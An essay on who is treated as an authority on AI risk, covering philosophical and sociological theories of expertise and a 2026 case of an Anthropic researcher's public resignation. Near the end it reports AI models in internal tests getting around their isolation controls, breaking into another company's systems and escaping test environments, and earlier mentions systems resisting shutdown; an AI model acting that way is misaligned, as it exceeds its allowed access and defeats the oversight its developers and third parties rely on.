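# Expertise in AI risk: who is treated as an authority on AI safety, and why

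## What expertise in AI risk means and who claims it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it. AI safety is the field of research aimed at preventing such harm. Professors, engineers, campaigners, philosophers and professional forecasters all speak publicly about AI risk, but no degree, licence or examination qualifies them to do so. A patient can check a surgeon's licence, but someone reading a warning from an "AI expert" has to rely on looser signs of knowledge, such as a prize, a list of publications or a job title at a famous company.

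AI risk does not belong to a single discipline. The closest thing to an official survey of it is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written at the request of governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. It lists risks of general-purpose AI (systems like ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task), including scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, unreliable software, lost jobs and weakened human judgement. It also lists loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

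Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds AI systems, covers only part of AI risk. Computer security specialists assess whether an AI program can break into a hospital's network. Safety engineers know how to look for hazards in complicated machinery before it fails. Philosophers have long argued about what a machine with its own goals would have reason to do, and social scientists study what happens to jobs and institutions. Forecasters estimate when developments will happen and how likely they are. Public policy specialists know what a law can and cannot make a company do. The senior advisers to the international review included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

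Some of what people in the field believe has never been published, so outsiders cannot look it up. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts because many of their ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces".

### Four kinds of claim

The phrase "AI expert" covers at least four kinds of claim, and a person qualified to make one kind may be poorly qualified to make another.

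Some claims concern how engineers build a model. They start with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then prepares the model for use. People who have done this work know it in a way that people who have only read papers do not, though even they understand the inner workings of the finished model poorly.

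Other claims are about what happens inside a company, such as which safety tests it ran, whether a manager overruled a warning, or which unreleased models the staff already use. A junior employee can know more about these things than a senior professor. Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know little about how companies develop, test and safeguard their most advanced models, and least about the systems that companies keep for internal use. Employees' knowledge is also limited, often to the work of their own team.

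Another question is what AI will be able to do in two or ten years. The international review gave four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Expert agreement on such questions can quickly become outdated. The review, which covered evidence up to December 2025, listed mathematics problems that need new insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By July 2026, *AISN #77*, an issue of the newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, included the solution of a longstanding open mathematics problem in its AI news.

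Claims about how likely catastrophe is depend on all of this, and also on how governments react, whether rival companies cooperate and what an attacker would attempt. There are no past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. For risks from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

The authority of AI builders on risk therefore depends largely on whether skill at building models carries over to judging the risk of catastrophe. One can argue that it does, since builders see first-hand how fast the systems improve and how little anyone understands them. But whether a capable system would ruin a society depends largely on politics, security and economics, which most builders have not studied. In *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* (Talking Points Memo, September 2026), Josh Marshall, a political journalist and self-described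 neophyte on AI, complained that many of the people sounding alarms "have little acquaintance with how the world works outside of the computing domain". He still accepted a narrower claim, closer to the programmers' own work, that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) frequently do things their programmers cannot predict.

### The people whom others treat as authorities

Academic computer scientists have the credentials that a stranger can read most easily. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international review, are the "godfathers of AI" of many headlines. Fewer young researchers now follow them into universities. According to Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, 71% of people with new AI doctorates join industry and 20% enter academia, against a roughly even split in 2011. Justen concludes that academics no longer shape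 the debate, which sits oddly with the weight the same guide gives to Hinton and Bengio. (Justen discloses a tie of his own: his employer, a centre for AI journalism, takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.)

Staff of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, can speak about the technology and about their employer, in which they may have a financial stake. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 people working at leading AI companies signed an appeal asking Washington to pace the technology's development, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* Former staff keep what they learned, but it goes out of date quickly because the field moves fast. Public statements by either group about a company's conduct or technology are insider testimony, which outsiders can seldom check.

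Another group learned the subject outside universities, by teaching themselves or through short training programmes. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, came out of one such programme, AI Safety Camp, and was published on a web forum in 2026. Two of its nine authors signed with usernames. Readers who want to judge its quality have to read it, because the bylines are little help.

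Policy and advocacy staff work for organizations that campaign for rules on AI, and some of these organizations also do research. The public often learns about these staff through books. For example, a photo caption in a report carried by KPBS (2025) on people who fear superhuman AI identified Nate Soares as co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Researchers on present harms study biased algorithms, surveillance, misinformation and the treatment of workers who label data. Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini are among the best known. Researchers in this group also tend to favour regulation, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes a camp that thinks AI progress is slower than people claim and often dismisses human-level AI as science fiction or a scam. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the usual picture of two hostile camps,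 ethics and alignment, a caricature. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

Finally, forecasters claim skill at prediction, and they can do their work without having trained a model. The Forecasting Research Institute supplied forecasts of AI capabilities to the international review, and the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of the coming years.

The groups overlap. Bengio holds positions at a university and a nonprofit laboratory, and led a review for governments. Paul Christiano helped invent a training method that the industry adopted, wrote a lot on an amateur forum and later held a senior safety post in the US government.

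### From a mailing list to the front page

Around 1995 a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky, joined the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Justen reports that the list also included Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company DeepMind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. By 2001 he was writing about how to make it benevolent, but he never found a design that satisfied him. In the 2000s people worked on the subject at small institutes, such as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and later discussed it on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. LessWrong readers vote on posts, and one of the highest-scoring of all time is Yudkowsky's list of reasons he believes AI will kill everyone.

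Money for work on AI risk came through effective altruism, a movement that began largely among Oxford philosophers and tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It first focused on extreme poverty. Leading members then began to give more weight to people who do not yet exist, which made extinction look like the worst outcome, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the century's most pressing existential threat. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the movement's most influential funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a sharp criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012. But the foundation changed its position and made AI risk an official area for grants four years later, and it has since given the cause more than $530 million. The field still had few of the usual marks of a science. In 2021 it had workshops at the large machine-learning conferences but no independent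 conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021).

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought people with far more conventional credentials into the debate about AI risk. In March 2023, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) still introduced Yudkowsky as an "AI safety evangelist". Within months, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a warning about extinction. Governments later became involved too, and Bengio and colleagues record that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the 2026 review.

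The alarm reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He was a member of the company's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). PBS News Hour reported that the warning had drawn more than 70 million views. A cover story by Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, followed within a week.

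People also disagreed about who deserved a hearing. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a wave of online attacks that portrayed former employees and safety groups as paid agents of some hidden interest, and argued that industry insiders were amplifying it. Johnston sides with the people under attack but concedes that well-funded groups are pushing the message about AI risk. Other sceptics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger for profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is a fair answer to the charge that they invented the fear to sell a product. It is a weaker answer to Marshall's point at Talking Points Memo that a regulatory pause would help preserve the leading companies' advantage, because they could benefit from a pause even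 if their leaders' warnings are sincere.

### Where the field ends

Who counts as an expert also depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine three definitions. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes work only to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

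The choice of conception determines who gets invited as an expert. The Safety Conception includes both a researcher who measures racial bias in face recognition and a philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power. The Catastrophic Conception includes the philosopher but not the bias researcher, and the Engineering Conception excludes the philosopher.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini contend that many people in the field would endorse the wide definition if asked but act on the catastrophic one. They want practice to match the wide definition because they think it better explains what the field's work has in common. Most technical research involves experiments on existing models, and the text in a chatbot's pretraining data is the reason it produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. They also expect the wide definition to prevent more harm, because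 no project or adviser would be at a disadvantage from the start because of the kind of danger they work on. Under the catastrophic definition, they point out, two teams could run similar experiments and only the one that added a paragraph about future systems would get credit for safety research.

One worry is that a wider field would neglect the risk of extinction. They answer that work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

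The explanatory argument is stronger than the practical one, which assumes a community that already consults people according to how much they know about reducing harm. Outsiders find that knowledge hard to judge, and a wider boundary would give them more candidates without helping them choose. Practice has also not moved in the direction the two philosophers hoped. The 2025 edition of the international review covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a UN panel.

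Writers disagree even about the history of the term "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini trace its use for catastrophic risks back to the term's first uses. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, however, it once referred to practical problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

### Knowing and being believed

Expertise is what a person knows or can do, while authority depends on whether others believe the person, quote them or ask their advice. Either can grow without the other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British advocacy group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video that the group paid an established creator to make with it drew 1.6 million. The group reached a much larger audience without knowing any more about AI. Conversely, an engineer may understand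 a model's training better than almost anyone but have little authority because their employer keeps the details secret.

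## Theories of expertise and of how outsiders can judge it

A patient whose two doctors disagree lacks the medical knowledge to decide which one is right. Plato discussed a version of this problem, and Goldman (2001) gave it a modern form in *Experts*, where a novice hears two self-described experts contradict each other. The novice cannot become an expert before having to decide, and so needs some other reason to trust one of them more.

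The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, because someone who does not know an expert's reasons for a belief may still have grounds for thinking the expert has good ones.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, clearly better than most people's, and the skill to work out correct answers to new questions, whatever their reputation. He also allows a weaker sense, for someone who knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it but may be wrong about the main questions. Today, people can check only this weaker kind of expertise about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can tell whose beliefs about an unprecedented event are mostly true, but a patient reader can find out who knows the experiments and the counterarguments.

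Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including the degrees they award), interests and biases, and track records. Nearly all of these are hard to use for AI risk.

### Judging an argument without knowing the subject

Novices can't understand some of what an expert says because the vocabulary is technical. Goldman points out that they can understand other statements perfectly well and still be unable to assess them. Many statements about AI risk are of this second kind. Because "A very capable system would resist being switched off" is in plain English, most people can form an opinion on it at once, and the argument looks easier to judge than it is. To judge whether present training methods produce such systems, they would need to know about experiments that few of them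 have read.

A novice can also watch how the experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one speaker answers every objection and the other never manages to, the novice may infer that the first speaker knows more, even without being able to judge the answers. He is wary of trusting whoever replies quickly and smoothly, because coaching also produces quick, smooth replies. His caution is relevant to public debates about AI, where a campaigner who has given the same talk many times may face an engineer who has never had to explain the work to a stranger. Written exchanges give both of them time to find their best reply.

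### What a speaker stands to gain

Goldman's evidence that interests affect experts' conclusions comes from medicine. A 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since an interest can also bias a sincere judgement.

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, to work out how much a speaker's stake in a claim should matter. Suppose the listener thinks a company's next model is as likely as not to have a dangerous flaw, which makes the odds one to one. Suppose also that an employee with nothing to gain would warn the public with probability 0.3 if the flaw existed and 0.1 if it didn't. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.1, or 3, so the listener should now put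 the odds of a flaw at three to one, a probability of 75%.

A speaker who gains from warning, through donations or book sales, might warn with probability 0.25 even if the claim were false. The multiplier would then fall to 0.3/0.25, or 1.2, and the listener should move only from 50% to about 55%. A more sceptical listener, who began at 10%, would move to 25% after a warning from the disinterested speaker and to about 12% after one from the speaker who gains.

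An employee who would lose money by speaking out is the opposite case. Suppose the employee warns of a flaw with probability 0.1 if it exists and 0.02 if it does not. A warning then multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by five, which raises a listener's estimate from 50% to 83%. (Whether real audiences give such warnings this extra credit is a question for experiments.) But the same employee's silence gives almost no reassurance. Its probability is 0.9 if the flaw exists and 0.98 if it does not, so it lowers the listener's estimate only from 50% to 48%.

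The model assumes that the listener knows these probabilities, which in practice are guesses. It also assumes that the warning comes without arguments or documents that someone could check, and that the speaker's interest mainly makes false warnings more common. If a salary doubled both probabilities, to 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio would still be 3 and the warning would be as strong evidence as before. A critic who shows that a speaker has a stake therefore also has to give some reason to think that the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

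Almost everyone in the AI debate has a stake, including campaigners and company staff. Goldman's advice helps most when only one of two experts has an interest. The philosopher Guerrero asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, or when the novice cannot tell which ones are. Guerrero suspects that this is our usual situation. Goldman worries about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks a second member of the field will hear the same overstatement.

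### When agreement adds weight

Goldman shows that counting how many people agree helps to get around one person's bias only if the additional people are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a listener has heard the disinterested warning above and is 75% confident that it is true. If a second, equally reliable person has looked into the matter separately and gives the same warning, the odds triple again, to nine to one, and the listener should be 90% confident. But if the second person repeats what the first one says four times in five, whether or not it is true, the multiplier is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the listener should stay at 75%.

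Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who would agree with an expert whether or not the expert's claim is true. Agreement from even a thousand such people would add no evidence for the claim. A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when the claim is true than when it is false.

A person's agreement with an argument can have value even if they learned it from someone else, as long as they checked it for flaws and would probably have rejected a bad argument. So learning ideas from Yudkowsky's essays or Bengio's lectures is no reason to discount a young AI safety researcher's agreement with them, unless the researcher would have accepted them even if the arguments were bad.

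Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can be informative, because choosing whom to follow can take judgement. If a careful official compares several researchers before siding with one, the choice is some evidence in that researcher's favour.

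For larger groups there is a convenient formula from statistics. Let n people estimate the same quantity, such as the probability of a catastrophe this century. Their errors are of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that everyone errs identically. If each error has variance s², the average of the n estimates has variance s²(1+(n−1)r)/n. Independent estimates would give s²/n. The group therefore carries the weight of

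n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent people. With 100 people and r = 0.3 this comes to 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Averaging cancels the mistakes that are peculiar to individuals and leaves the shared ones in place. Adding 900 more people hardly helps, since the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is also about 3.3.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair is equally correlated. Real groups have clusters, such as the staff of one company or the readers of one forum, and a new person from outside a cluster adds more than another from within it. The correlation is between people's errors, so agreement does no harm when everyone has found the right answer. The formula also doesn't account for a fixed bias. If everyone's estimate is 20 points too high, the average will be 20 points too high however large the group is.

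The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but it suggests how to interpret the appeal in which more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the government to pace development. The signatories work for a handful of firms, read much of the same research and could probably guess what their colleagues thought. Their number is therefore much weaker evidence that the danger is real than it seems. It is better evidence that concern inside the companies extends beyond a few disgruntled employees. Goldman similarly argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

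### Credentials and track records

Goldman treats a degree or a professional post as a kind of agreement by established experts that someone they have examined knows what they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who award it, and it covers only what they examined. Hinton and Bengio earned their honours for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, so those honours show that other scientists think highly of their understanding of how such systems learn. No comparable body has tested anyone's ability to estimate the odds of catastrophe.

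Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because novices can sometimes check them without help. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Only a specialist can judge the forecast now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. If a person's forecasts keep coming true, the public can recognise that person as an expert without learning any astronomy. Experts confirmed in this way can then vouch for others and train them.

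Outsiders can check some claims about AI, just as they can check a predicted eclipse. For example, they can see whether models solve a certain kind of mathematics problem by the year someone forecast. They cannot check a forecast of extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to judge the forecaster if it came true, and a safe century would hardly refute someone who had put the risk at 10%. A good record on AI capabilities is also only partial evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. When experts vouch for one another on catastrophe, the vouching therefore doesn't start from anyone whose skill at forecasting it has been confirmed.

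### A checklist for citizens

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes criteria meant for anyone with a high school education and a web browser. She asks citizens to judge whether a speaker is in a position to know, is honest, and is accountable to other people who know the subject.

She ranks people by their knowledge of a scientific field, with laypeople at the bottom. Above them come holders of science degrees, then scientists with doctorates in other fields, then outside scientists with a relevant skill such as statistics, and then people with a doctorate in the field itself. The top three levels are active researchers in the field, researchers whose findings other experts build on, and leaders who win the major prizes. The weight a citizen should give to testimony rises steeply at these top three levels.

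Conflicts of interest and misleading quotation count against a speaker's honesty. Refusing without good reason to share data counts against their accountability, as does taking ideas to the press before making the case to other experts. Anderson also has a test that needs no technical knowledge. If one side answers an objection in detail and the other just repeats the objection, a bystander can see that the second side has stopped taking part in the discussion.

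Anderson tried the checklist on climate change, and it worked well. The first results of a simple web search led to a survey of research papers. Of those papers, 75% endorsed or assumed that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position, and none disagreed.

A citizen who applies the same method to AI risk has to decide which field's ladder to use. Hinton is on the top rung in machine learning. In AI safety the ladder lacks several rungs, because much of the work appeared on web forums and the usual journals and learned societies came late or not at all. People on every side do poorly on the accountability tests. Researchers who write for forums and newspapers have often bypassed peer review, and the companies withhold the data outsiders would need to check their claims. The companies can cite security, which is sometimes a good reason. Anderson's test of whether people respond to objections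 works best here, because anyone can apply it to a written exchange.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. This would leave most citizens without a view on the probability of extinction, which is arguably correct. But a government that waits for consensus is deciding to let development continue in the meantime. Uncertainty can also be a reason to take precautions, as when people insure a house without knowing whether it will burn down. Anderson also denies that scientists have any special expertise in value judgements, which implies that they have no special authority to decide how much risk is worth running.

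### Doing the work and talking about it

Anderson's ladder ranks people largely by certificates and publications, and it would have misjudged the sheep farmers of Cumbria in northern England. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated their hills. Government scientists advised on what to do with the flocks and took little notice of the farmers. The farmers knew how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on that land, and they had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of the case to argue that these farmers were experts without certificates. Collins and Evans dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody might have it, when only a small group of people knew what the farmers knew.

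The sociologists Collins and Evans call what the farmers had contributory expertise, which means knowing enough to add to the work of a field. Interactional expertise means knowing enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do the work. A reviewer in American Scientist described it as being able to "talk the talk" but not "walk the walk", and named Collins as the prototype. Collins spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and learned to discuss the subject convincingly, although he could not do the experiments or the mathematics. Collins and Evans add referred expertise, which a manager has after doing research in a related science. The manager cannot do the staff's work but knows what such work involves.

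An engineer who trains AI models has contributory expertise in training them. A good technology journalist or legislative aide may have interactional expertise, and the head of a laboratory who last wrote code years ago has something like referred expertise. Judging the risk of catastrophe draws on several fields, so somebody has to be able to talk to both the engineers and the biosecurity specialists. Interactional expertise therefore deserves more respect here than it usually gets. Collins and Evans argue that when two groups need to pool what they know, only one has to understand the other's language, but that group must then take responsibility for combining the knowledge.

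Self-taught AI safety researchers might compare themselves to the sheep farmers. The comparison holds for work on existing models, where an experiment succeeds or fails regardless of who runs it. It doesn't hold for catastrophe, because the farmers had watched their sheep for decades and seen what went wrong, whereas nobody has had that kind of practice with runaway AI. Psychologists who study skill find that experience teaches little without such feedback.

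Anderson ranks scientists who speak outside their specialty a little above the public, while Collins and Evans count them as members of it. Collins and Evans also observe that people far from a scientific dispute tend to be more certain about it than the people involved in it, because those at a distance hear only simplified accounts. A physicist's certainty that AI will kill everyone, or that it cannot, may therefore be a sign that the physicist is far from the dispute.

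Collins and Evans can say who is an expert within a field, but they admit to having almost nothing to say about which fields count as having real expertise, beyond remarking that astronomy does and astrology does not. This gap matters for AI risk because critics who dismiss human-level AI as science fiction are disputing whether the field counts. They may accept that someone has thought about superhuman machines for 20 years but deny that there was anything to learn.

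### Is a model builder who forecasts extinction trespassing?

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to judge well. It introduces them with the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran trials and found no such effects. Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs the resources of two or more fields.

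The probability that AI causes human extinction depends on politics and biology as well as on machine learning. People who build AI could argue that their analytical skills carry over to those other fields, but Ballantyne reviews a century of research on the transfer of learning and finds little support for this. Skills transfer most easily between similar situations. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target when its depth changed. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper in a school setting.

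People can also be too quick to apply their skills to a new field. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number. An engineer who is used to seeing models improve smoothly with more computing power may be tempted to predict the behaviour of parliaments by the same kind of extrapolation. Ballantyne adds that people who lack competence in a field often can't tell that they lack it, so a trespasser's confidence is not good evidence of competence.

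The builders have a partial defence against the charge of trespassing, which is that no established discipline covers the question of extinction by AI. By Ballantyne's definition, experts have enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably or responsibly. If nobody has that much evidence about catastrophe, an economist or a political scientist who gives a confident number is no better placed than an engineer. The defence is only partial because specialists do have expertise on parts of the question. People who study biological weapons, for example, know things about pathogens that most programmers have never heard of.

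Ballantyne objects to experts giving confident answers to another field's questions, but accepts that they may look into them. Experts may also make conditional claims. A builder is entitled to say, "If companies train much more capable systems with today's methods, nobody will be able to check what those systems are aiming at", because that is a claim about machine learning. Collaborators from the other fields can give a trespasser what Ballantyne calls an easement, or right of way, by testing the parts of an argument that the trespasser cannot. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they still need a good sense of when and to whom to defer.

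When a model builder who has not worked with people from other fields makes a bare statement such as "there is a 30% chance that AI kills us all", it looks like trespassing on those fields, whereas a warning that nobody knows how to control the systems now under construction does not. The same standard applies to builders who call the danger negligible, since they too are forecasting politics and war, but listeners tend to notice trespassing only when they disagree with the speaker.

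*What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, a 2021 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, faults Ballantyne for concentrating on trespassers who realise what they are doing. It argues that a good account should also cover those who never admit it, and should explain why it matters that the trespasser is an expert in something. In AI, it matters partly because a famous computer scientist who predicts extinction starts with trust earned by work on a different question, whereas an unknown person has to persuade people.

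### Authority as something people win

Unlike the philosophers, who ask whom the public ought to believe, sociologists in one tradition study how some people come to be believed, and try to do so without first deciding who is right.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science to outsiders. One of his examples is the physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observed facts when he competed with the clergy, but as pure theory when he competed with engineers, whose steam engines seemed to have been developed without help from academic scientists. Gieryn uses the term "boundary-work" for choosing which qualities to attribute to science so that it compares well with whatever lies outside it.

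Gieryn identifies three aims. Scientists may want to expand into territory others hold, as Tyndall did. They may want to keep rivals out, as when anatomists in Edinburgh shut out the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull. Or they may want to protect their independence. In 1982, when American officials wanted to restrict publications that might help the Soviet military, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic knowledge, far removed from weapons. In discussing funding, the same report stressed how much technology owed to university research. Gieryn does not accuse anyone of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied.

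All three aims of boundary-work are visible in the AI debate. Engineers who make pronouncements about the future of work are extending their authority into another field. Calling someone a "doomer" or an "evangelist" excludes them from the group of serious researchers, and a safety researcher who dismisses work on biased algorithms as a different subject is also excluding it from the field. A company that blames harm on customers who misused its model is protecting its independence. The dispute over how to define AI safety is boundary-work as well, with grants at stake. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn found no stable criteria that always separate science from non-science, and held that much of science's credibility depends on what happens to its claims after they leave the laboratory for courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms.

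Political scientists have studied what happens when such claims reach governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, describes an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for testing knowledge, and a policy project. Officials turn to these networks when they face a technical problem and do not know where their country's interests lie. Members frame the issue, propose policies and sometimes take government posts, which makes their influence last. Haas and his colleagues traced this process in ozone protection and nuclear arms control. Members need not be natural scientists, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research looked only at scientists.

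People who work on catastrophic AI risk fit much of this description. They share a concern for humanity's long-term survival and a belief that very capable AI systems will be hard to control, and many want governments to slow or supervise development. They agree less about evidence, since some trust philosophical argument and others trust only experiments. Researchers on present harms form something like a rival community with its own values and policies. Haas's theory predicts that officials who face uncertainty will consult whichever network is organised and available. That network may still be wrong, and Haas notes that even well-meant shared beliefs can have serious unintended consequences.

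In a study of the rise in autism diagnoses, the sociologist Gil Eyal distinguished experts, who claim a task as theirs, from expertise, the whole network of people, tools, concepts and institutions that gets the task done. Parents of autistic children were part of that network alongside therapists and psychologists. Applied to AI, this suggests looking beyond a famous scientist's credentials to the resources behind a risk assessment. Even a brilliant researcher may have little evidence to work from without access to the model, tests that measure something relevant, computing power, and staff who are free to report bad results.

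### Where the two traditions conflict

Much of the sociology is compatible with Goldman's account. Tyndall, for example, could have won authority through clever presentation and also known a lot of physics. The two traditions disagree about whether there is any standard of expertise apart from who wins the contest for authority. Goldman thinks there is, and that a society can be wrong about who its experts are. He contrasts this with an extreme view, which some readers find in the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with one another. On that view, agreement among scientists would be evidence only of successful negotiation.

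Collins and Evans are sociologists who broke with part of their field over whether expertise is real. Their critics said that one can tell who the experts were only after a controversy ends. Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress and reply that politicians have to choose their advisers before then. They also point out that sociologists work hard to understand the sciences they study and sometimes fail, which would be odd if expertise were only a label. This is a good argument that skill is real, but it does less to show that scientists deserve the last word on their own subjects. For that, Collins and Evans appeal to a preference, saying that "this is the kind of society we like".

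Goldman's side of the dispute is hard to give up on AI risk, because if expertise were whatever the public contest produced, nobody could say that a country had listened to the wrong people about AI, even after a disaster. But the sociologists explain better how the contest works, and their findings provide numbers that the philosophers' models need. For example, to estimate how independent 100 opinions are, someone has to find out who trained with whom, who pays them and which forums they read.

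## Cases of AI company staff who resigned and warned the public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Almost no one who saw it is likely to have heard of him before, so they had to judge his warning about human extinction by what he and others said about him. Geoffrey Hinton, Leopold Aschenbrenner and David Robinson also left AI companies and spoke out, but they differed from Coxon in how long they had stayed, what they had worked on and what they stood to lose.

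### The resignation post

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted Coxon's post in full. Coxon wrote that he had researched pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He expected AI systems to become superhuman soon, to be able to hack anything and to acquire real power. He wrote that the people building them "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sober words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

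Coxon then addressed the objection that people who believed this would stop. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but thought no rival would behave responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought a private company should not take it.

Coxon was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, partly because of an incident that July. During internal tests, OpenAI's models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought preventing a global race might also take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

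Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of competition. He did not call the work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This matters for judging Coxon, because an accusation of fakery would need evidence of particular deceptions, and he offered none.

### How the warning spread

The post had over 115 million views the day after the resignation, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for Axios. By the following afternoon it had over 150 million, according to Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so these numbers overstate how many people read it.

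Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* expressed astonishment at the size of the reaction to what it considered old news, and noted that Coxon did not claim to be revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread so widely when so many others had not. In an interview with WIRED, Coxon attributed the reaction to timing. Several AI models had recently escaped from the closed environments in which companies test them, and people were already nervous.

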